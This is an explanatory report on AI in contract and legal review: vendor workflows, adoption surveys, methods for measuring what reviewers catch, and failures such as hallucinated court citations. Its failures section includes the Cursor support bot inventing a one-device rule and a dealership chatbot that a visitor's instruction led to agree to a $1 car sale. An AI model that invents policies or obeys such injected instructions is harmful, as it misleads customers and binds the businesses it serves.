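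GitLab reduces its lawyers' workload mainly by restricting negotiation. Customers can accept its standard subscription terms with a click, and its standard data protection terms are already signed and posted online. Sales staff may open negotiations only above a revenue threshold. For a $30,000 order with little prospect of growth, GitLab expects minimal changes to its terms. It warns that a customer's own form will probably need extensive changes and more time, whatever the order is worth. Requests for unusual terms that deserve leadership's attention go through a separate escalation process.

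The code-search company Sourcegraph has a similar rule in its *Contract Review and Signature Authority Policy*. Sales staff offer the company's own NDA first. If a customer insists on a different form, the salesperson must send the legal team one sentence explaining why it should make an exception. For suppliers, the company does not review any NDA but its own. Sourcegraph sets its lawyers a target of two business days to review an agreement on its own form and three for one on someone else's.

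Both companies thus steer customers towards the company's own form and expect someone else's form to take their lawyers longer. This approach makes them somewhat less flexible. It also depends on bargaining power, because a small supplier has to read its largest customer's form if that customer insists on using it.

### Lawyers who check every contract

Crosby, a law firm in New York, uses AI to review contracts for fast-growing technology companies. Customers send contracts by Slack or email. Software identifies each contract's type and urgency and routes it to one of Crosby's lawyers, who receives suggested changes and flagged exceptions. The customer does not necessarily have its own lawyer review the contract.

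Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster* gives Crosby's own figures of a 58-minute median turnaround and 1,000 contracts every three weeks. Review that might usually take hours often takes 30 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 contracts need 500 hours of lawyers' time, or about four full-time lawyers over the three weeks. Ryan Daniels, Crosby's chief executive, hopes to reduce review to three to five minutes of deeper thought per contract, which would need less than one full-time lawyer for the same number of contracts.

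A check this short might not be enough. In Lijo's example, a lawyer would find 45% of errors in three minutes and nearly all in 30. To keep the same quality, Crosby would need much better software, or software that made errors much easier to see.

Crosby charges by the document instead of by the hour. This removes the usual incentive to spend too long on a contract but creates one to spend too little. In *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, a podcast hosted by Sequoia Capital, one of Crosby's investors, Daniels calls legal work a "credence good", meaning that customers need an expert to judge its quality. Daniels gives this as a reason to have a lawyer look at each contract, but it also means that customers may not notice if the lawyer looks less closely.

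Crosby's other founder, John Sarihan, said on the podcast that the company tracks turnaround, how many times a person handles each contract, and how long each of those steps takes. It wants fewer of these steps. He also said that language models reach 90% accuracy with almost no effort, while getting to 99% is extremely difficult. He did not describe a test behind the 90%, and neither the podcast's summary nor Upstarts Media's article gives an error rate for the contracts Crosby sends back.

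Reviewing every contract also limits growth. Sacra's *Crosby Lawyer in the Loop Model* points out that Crosby, unlike a software company, has to recruit and manage more lawyers as its volume rises.

Other legal teams report similar savings with a lawyer still in charge. The British law firm Shoosmiths has a tool that compares draft contracts with the firm's precedents and playbooks, and senior lawyers sign off the results. The firm aims to cut review by several hours per document, according to LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026). Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’* reports that privacy impact assessments at Anthropic, which examine how a product uses personal data, used to take two to three hours and now take 20 minutes with human oversight. The figure comes from one of Anthropic's lawyers, and Anthropic sells the tool.

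### Walmart's negotiating software

In a pilot of software from the vendor Pactum, described in Harvard Business Review in 2022, Walmart's lawyers made sure before negotiations began that the chatbot's script and the resulting contract met company standards. The company also decided which trade-offs the chatbot could offer, such as what a supplier would get for waiting 60 days to be paid instead of 10. It started with suppliers it had already approved and with goods and services it does not resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

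Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated, according to a summary by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser. Walmart later used AI to agree replenishment terms without a person approving each deal. MIT CTL reports that the shipping company Maersk also uses AI to negotiate, but a human expert approves the final agreement.

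Later figures for Walmart are higher. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that Pactum put the average saving at 3% across negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports at least 5% in additional value on more than $7 billion of spending at Walmart International, and savings of 7% to 8% on $1 billion a year at Maersk. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the MIT Sloan figures cover automated negotiation in general, including electronic auctions, and "additional value" can include more than a lower price.

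Pactum reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the industrial company Honeywell, where payment terms improved by 10%. Fox Business reported that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, but a supplier might also prefer a negotiator that concedes too much.

All these results concern price, payment and speed, so they don't show how often the software agreed to something it should not have. The possible damage is limited, though, if the contract's wording is fixed and the software negotiates only a few numbers. If it may concede at most 2% on a $200,000 supply agreement, its worst decision costs $4,000. When an AI tool rewrites a liability clause, the possible loss has no such limit. The more serious danger for Walmart is a mistake in the limits set for the software, because the software would repeat it with every supplier.

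### Extracting data from thousands of contracts

At OpenAI, finance experts check the data that AI extracts from signed contracts, and OpenAI reports that this arrangement halved review time. In a later account of its work with the accounting firm PwC, OpenAI reports that the finance team used its Codex agent to process five times as many contracts without adding staff. OpenAI has not published an error rate for the extraction system.

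OpenAI's description does not make it entirely clear how much the finance experts read. The company writes that they "review the structured output", but also that the system highlights what is unusual and people then review it. Experts who check only the highlighted terms will probably miss a wrong renewal date that looks ordinary, which they could catch if they checked everything.

In Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* (2026), Nimal Hemelge, an executive at the legal services company Factor, describes a software company that analysed 17,000 contracts in days instead of months during a service crisis. Hemelge also describes a games company that extracted data on its rights in about one minute per contract, and a media company that identified and processed 40,000 agreements for a lawsuit. Hemelge does not name the clients or give error rates.

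Checking each of the 17,000 contracts for five minutes would take about 1,400 hours, or a 40-hour week for 35 people. The company must have used a large team, spent less than five minutes on each contract, or left many results unread. Sampling would be sensible in a crisis, but even if an audit of 300 contracts found no errors, up to about 170 of the 17,000 could still be wrong.

Some extraction errors are caused by how documents were filed before the AI read them. Catherine Carroll, head of legal operations at the document software vendor iManage, describes two common problems in Legal Futures' *AI can interrogate your contracts* (2026). A company may have filed one customer's documents under five different names, so the AI treats them as five customers and separates the amendments from the main agreement. It may also have saved three versions of a contract as "final", with nothing to show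 which one is binding.

In either case, the AI can copy a renewal date correctly from the wrong document. A reviewer who only compares the date with its source passage will find that they match, so the reviewer also has to check whether a later amendment or another version exists. Carroll recommends cleaning up the old files in order of risk, with high-value and automatically renewing contracts among the priorities, and having a person review the results before anyone relies on them.

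The four main examples divide the work quite differently:

| Process | Who checks each result | What reaches legal staff |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab: agreements that need a signature | Legal team | Every agreement |
| Crosby: customers' contracts | Crosby's lawyers | Every contract |
| Walmart: replenishment terms | Nobody | Script and limits, before negotiations start |
| OpenAI: contract data | Finance experts | No share reported |

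### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover many more organisations, but most come from companies that sell to legal departments. Everlaw, which sells litigation software, worked with Wakefield Research to survey 300 US in-house legal professionals. According to Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (October 2026), 86% of teams used generative AI for legal work, 37% extensively and 49% for selected tasks.

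Everlaw compares this with 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the samples differ. The 2025 survey, which Everlaw ran with the Association of Corporate Counsel, had 657 respondents in 30 countries.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, found much lower use in surveys cited by Williams. In 2025, 26% of legal professionals used generative AI, and in 2026 organisation-wide use reached roughly 40%. In Everlaw's survey, a team counts as a user even if only two of its lawyers use a chatbot and the company has not adopted AI throughout the organisation. At the high end, *State of AI in Legal* (2026), from the contract software vendor Ironclad, reports that 92% of 822 respondents in law firms and companies used AI for legal work.

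*New Research*, Everlaw's own summary (Pasternak, 2026), reports that 92% of respondents saw "measurable cost savings". That figure may come from a question about savings from outside law firms' use of AI, which 13% of respondents called significant, 56% moderate and 23% slight, for a total of 92%. If so, it shows that respondents believed they had saved money, but not that they had measured the savings.

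Among teams that use law firms, 54% were already sending them less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to do so within a year. This saves fees, but the company also loses the firm's review. If its own lawyers now check contracts that a law firm used to check, any estimate of the savings should account for their time.

Williams reports that 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working. The figure comes from an Axiom survey, which the research company InsightDynamo ran in March 2026. Axiom, a company that supplies lawyers to legal departments, reports the finding in nearly the same words. Its *Legal AI is Everywhere* (2026) describes the sample as 528 in-house legal leaders in six countries, 77% of them at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

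According to Axiom's *Legal AI's ROI Mirage* (2026), 17% of teams that used AI had established metrics and tracked their returns regularly. Another 51% tracked returns or productivity inconsistently and without a formal framework, 29% were developing an approach, and fewer than 3% had no plans to measure. Most of the 83% without regular, formal measurement therefore still measured something.

Even so, 61% of respondents said that returns had met or exceeded their expectations, and every team that used AI planned to spend more. Axiom sells help with AI, so it benefits if legal departments believe they are measuring badly. Everlaw has the opposite interest, but its *81% of CLOs Say GenAI Accelerates Legal Work* reported much the same problem a year earlier. Most legal leaders named speed as a top benefit, while only a small minority of departments tracked advanced measures of outcomes.

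The Axiom and Everlaw findings on law firms' prices can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because a firm can bill fewer hours at the same rate. Axiom found that 92% of in-house teams expected or were negotiating lower rates because of AI, but that few were getting them.

They also provide little evidence that contract review is the main source of savings. Only 7% of Axiom's respondents named it the use with the highest return, compared with 39% for legal research, but Ironclad, whose business is contracts, reports that contract review is the most impactful use.

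Few surveys ask about errors. A 2026 Deloitte survey did, covering more than 1,100 people at organisations that had already automated some work on agreements. Law360's *AI-Powered Legal Ops Is Starting To Pay Off On Deals* reports that 37% of the legal respondents said they had reclaimed time, and 29% of all respondents reported a reduction in risk exposure, errors and compliance costs. Because the 29% figure combines three outcomes, it may include companies that reported lower costs without having counted errors.

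In Axiom's survey, error reduction was the most common measure among teams that tracked AI's value, at 58%, ahead of time savings at 36%. A team can't tell whether errors have fallen unless it knows how many it made before, and Docusign reports that many legal teams have no consistent baseline for error rates or contract times. One Docusign respondent wondered whether AI saves any time if a person still has to check the result.

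### Why hours and approvals do not measure review

Organisations report hours saved most readily. LegalOn's *2026 In-House Legal Pulse* (2026), from another contract software vendor, puts the saving at about six weeks of contract review a year. Hours saved don't show whether review is faster because errors are easier to find or because people have stopped looking for them.

The time may also have moved to someone else. Suppose a lawyer used to spend 30 minutes on a contract and now spends 10, while a salesperson spends 25 minutes on a new check. The legal department reports saving 20 minutes, but the company as a whole spends 5 minutes more. If the lawyer costs $3 a minute and the salesperson $1, the company's cost still falls from $90 to $55. The company has to record both people's time to work out either total.

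Approval counts are no better. Below, three reviewers each see 200 AI redlines and approve 190:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong redlines among the 200 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong redlines rejected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct redlines rejected | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong redlines approved | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Reviewers A, B and C have identical approval rates, even though A makes no mistakes, B catches a quarter of the errors, and C catches none and rejects good work. The approval rate therefore doesn't show how well each of them reviews. A legal stamp like GitLab's has the same limitation, because it proves that a lawyer approved the contract but not how closely the lawyer read it.

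Williams recommends measuring how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, two rates taken from research on how people use automated systems. For reviewer B, these are 100% and 25%. The second rate matters more for safety, and a company can calculate it only if it knows which outputs were wrong.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

A company can measure how many AI errors its reviewers catch by having a second lawyer re-read a random sample of reviewed contracts and compare the AI's original redline with the final text. Suppose the second lawyer reads 100 contracts and finds that the AI made an error in 20, of which the first reviewer corrected 14. The reviewer's catch rate is 70%, and 6% of the contracts still contain an error. With only 20 errors, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the company should add samples over time. The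 second lawyer should read each contract before the AI's report, to avoid overlooking clauses the AI missed.

This is only possible if the log contains the AI's original output. If the system overwrites the draft with the corrected version, there is no record of what the reviewer contributed.

The escalation rule needs its own test. Suppose a company's software sends 300 of 1,000 monthly contracts to lawyers, who correct 60, and approves the other 700. An audit of 200 approved contracts finds two that a lawyer should have corrected, which suggests about seven among the 700. On that estimate, the rule sent lawyers roughly 60 of the 67 contracts that needed correction, or 90%. Two contracts are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure could be as low as 71%.

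The company can then calculate its review cost per corrected contract. If each of the 300 escalated contracts takes 30 minutes of a lawyer's time at $3 a minute, the monthly cost is $27,000, or $450 per corrected contract. The company should also add the costs of waiting time, playbook updates and the audit itself.

An average like this can hide a badly chosen rule. Suppose 150 of the 300 contracts reached lawyers only because of a rule on confidentiality periods, and lawyers corrected just three of them. That rule costs $4,500 per corrected contract, compared with about $237 for the other rules combined. Unless a wrong confidentiality period typically costs the company more than $4,500, the company should loosen the rule and have its lawyers spend that time reviewing customers' own forms.

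## Reported failures of review

Few companies publish how many errors their reviewers catch, so most public evidence of failed review comes from court decisions and news reports. Most of these concern court filings rather than contracts, but they show in detail how review failed. In some cases nobody planned a check. In others, a lawyer skipped it, the checkers missed the error, or the person who used the AI could not judge the risk.

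### Chatbots that answered customers unchecked

Air Canada had to pay damages in *Moffatt* after its chatbot misstated the airline's fare rules. Other companies have dealt with similar mistakes without a ruling. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching between computers logged them out. When one customer emailed support, an AI system replied under the name "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Some customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, and the company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

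Customers believed the answer because many software licences limit the number of devices. A label warns them to be careful, but it doesn't stop the system from inventing another rule. Cursor could also have an employee review any reply that states a restriction missing from its published terms.

In December 2023, a sales chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new SUV for $1. A visitor, Chris Bakke, had told it to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The dealership took the chatbot offline. Bakke would have struggled to enforce the offer, because it was so obviously a mistake. A more believable error, such as promising 60 days for refunds when the terms allow 30, is more dangerous.

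### Lawyers who skipped a required check

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known failure in court, lawyers cited, and later vouched for, six decisions that ChatGPT had invented (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, 2026).

Three years later, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi punished the lawyers on both sides. Tom Withers had sued the city for breach of contract over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited four nonexistent cases across two filings, and Withers's lawyers cited two in one filing. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when the court could not find the cases.

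The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research tool. She did not verify it, although most of her professional courses in 2025 had covered AI. The court also found that she knew the tool was not designed for Mississippi law. Withers's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, practised alone and had no AI policy. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after the hearing, Wilson filed two more documents with invented authorities in another court.

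Kathryn Williams did not check, despite the policy, and the judge treated her disregard of it as bad faith. The judge found that Wilson had also acted in bad faith, even though Wilson had no policy to follow. The court fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and barred both from appearing before it for two years.

Each filing also carried a second lawyer's signature. Out-of-state lawyers in that court must work with a Mississippi lawyer, who shares responsibility for the case. Withers's local lawyer discussed the drafts with Wilson but did not look up the citations. The city's local lawyer had allowed Kathryn Williams to add his signature to documents he had not read. Neither local lawyer knew that their co-counsel had used AI. The court fined each of them $1,000 and removed them from the case. Their clients lost a trial date and had to find new lawyers.

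When a company requires two approvals for a contract, the second approver may sign only because the first one did. If each approver independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both, but if the second doesn't check, 30% get through and the log still shows two approvals. Techdirt describes a longer chain in a California case, where a false citation passed from a Reddit post through the client, both sides' lawyers and a judge's signed order into the appeal without anyone checking it.

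In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over Alabama's prisons, lawyers also ignored their firm's rules on AI. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes that such rules offer no protection when individual lawyers disregard them. That is true in these cases, but when a policy works, there is no false citation to punish, so sanctions orders can't show whether firms with policies make fewer mistakes than firms without them.

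### A check that missed the errors

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, had a policy on AI use, two compulsory training modules and a further safeguard. On April 9, 2026, it still filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

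In its letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that whoever prepared the motion had not followed its AI policy, which told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also admitted that its ordinary citation review had missed the invented material, along with other errors that people seem to have made. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The firm listed about 40 corrections across several documents, for errors including wrong volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cases. It then re-read its other filings in the matter and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

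The second failure is more troubling because a citation review should catch a false quotation whether a person or a machine wrote it. The errors were also easy to find, since a reviewer can look up a quotation in minutes. Above the Law suspects that people edit AI drafts less strictly, but does not know how the firm used AI here. Because this was an emergency motion, time pressure is at least as plausible an explanation.

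Restrepo and colleagues argue that an AI system can write correctly for a long stretch and then begin to invent. Partial checks in particular might therefore fail, because a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs sound may relax just before the first false one. Their evidence is a mathematical model of one component of a language model, with values chosen to imitate *Mata*, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. Still, a reviewer who has time to check only some clauses should pick them from the whole contract instead of the first few pages.

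### Employees who take legal questions to a chatbot

Self-service can harm a company even when the chatbot's answer is correct, because the conversation may become evidence. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from opponents and the government. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided whether the privilege also protects what a person writes with a public AI tool.

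Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. On his own initiative, he used Claude to write reports about his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

Rakoff ruled that the government could read the reports Heppner had prepared using Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but ruled against him because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude's disclaimer states that it does not give such advice. Sending the reports to his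 lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. It did not apply to the reports for a similar reason, since Heppner had acted alone and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, the tool "might arguably" have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's finances.

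Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against concluding that all use of AI gives up privilege. The ruling by Rakoff, a trial judge, does not bind other courts, and he openly disagreed with an earlier New York decision that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product.

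The ruling changes little for most contract work. The salesperson's NDA goes to the other side anyway, so its wording was never secret. The risk arises when an employee asks a public chatbot candid questions, such as whether the company has already broken a contract or how it could get out of one, because the customer's lawyers may later be able to read them.

Pasting in a lawyer's advice is risky too. Rakoff wrote that Heppner gave up privilege in any legal advice he typed into Claude. *Heppner* did not involve the separate question of whether one salesperson can in this way give up privilege that belongs to the company.

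A company could answer Rakoff's second objection by using a business account with strict confidentiality terms. If a lawyer asked an employee to use the tool for a particular matter, the company could also argue that the tool was acting as the lawyer's agent. A general email encouraging staff to try the chatbot first would probably support that argument much less. But closer direction may also make the lawyers responsible for supervising self-service.

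Such conversations hurt the games publisher Krafton in a dispute over its purchase of the studio Unknown Worlds. Krafton could owe a further $250 million under the purchase agreement. According to Fortune (2026), the judge found that Krafton's chief executive feared having agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted ChatGPT on a "takeover" strategy to avoid the payment. In March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton had broken the agreement by dismissing three executives without proper cause and seizing control of the studio (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment.

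Krafton's chief executive used AI to plan a way around a valid contract clause, and the plan then helped the other side. Sidley Austin's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* concludes from the case that executives' own prompts may not be privileged or protected from disclosure.

Employees can also create such records without asking a legal question. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) discusses an August ruling in which AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the official minutes. A company that lets AI transcribe its contract negotiations should therefore decide who will check the transcript and how long to keep it.

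### What the hallucination database counts

The largest collection of failures is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the French researcher Damien Charlotin began in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out false citations that no court discussed. A British list, which also counts suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

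The total includes many cases in which courts did not punish a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor of legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and many of the rest ended with a warning.

The database's growth also doesn't show how fast errors are increasing. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it more than tripled in eleven months. But Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases. If they cover the whole database, the other 944 cases date from before 2026, and Charlotin found over 200 of those after the December count.

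The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. That is plausible, but cases discovered late could still raise the recent figures, and rulings lag behind filings. In *Withers*, for example, the lawyers filed the false citations in late 2025, and the court did not punish them until June 2026.

The database shows that review can fail, and often how, but it cannot show how often this happens. Calculating an error rate from these counts would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as containing AI text in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but a rise this large means that the number of bad filings could have grown even if each AI-assisted filing became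 less likely to contain errors. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The database also records mainly errors that a reader can find by looking up a source, such as invented cases, false quotations and repealed laws. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A brief that overlooks the best available precedent may contain nothing false, so it would not appear in the database. Williams reports that a New York judge considers it a major problem when AI-generated filings ignore binding appeal rulings.

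### Why errors in contracts are harder to see

Vaquill AI counted 135 American contract-law entries involving lawyers. These are contract lawsuits in which a lawyer filed false material, as in *Withers*, so they are not evidence that AI drafted or reviewed a contract badly.

Court records will reveal only a small share of the AI errors in contracts. An opponent in a lawsuit gains by exposing a false citation and can usually do so within days, but the other side of a contract may gain by keeping quiet about an error. For example, a customer who notices that the supplier's AI has accepted unlimited liability for lost data has every reason to sign.

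Even a serious mistake may stay hidden for years. A missing cap on liability for data loss does no harm until data is lost, and in New York a party generally has six years after a breach of contract to sue. Most companies adopted generative AI too recently for many of those disputes to have ended.

Further cases stay hidden because companies settle them privately. The two companies may agree to amend the contract, split the loss or go to confidential arbitration. If they go to court, the judge will usually consider what the clause means, not who drafted it, so the decision may never mention AI.

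Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of 100,000 AI-reviewed contracts contain an error missed in review. If one error in 50 causes a dispute and one dispute in 20 reaches a judgment, there would be 40 disputes and two judgments, and possibly neither judgment would mention AI. A 2% error rate could therefore leave almost no public record.

Late discovery and private settlement are more convincing explanations for the scarcity of reported disputes than a low rate of serious errors. Tests of AI on contract work make it hard to believe that errors are rare. Serious errors could still be rare, because companies use AI mostly for review, where a lawyer often reads the contract as well, and many mistakes never cost anyone money.

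Insurers could help to separate these explanations. A law firm that misses a clause may have to notify its professional liability insurer long before any judgment, and the insurer also learns about claims that settle. If insurers recorded whether AI had drafted or reviewed the contract, and whether a person had checked it, their files would include failures that never reach a court. The files would still leave out errors that a company's own staff make and the company pays for without making a claim.
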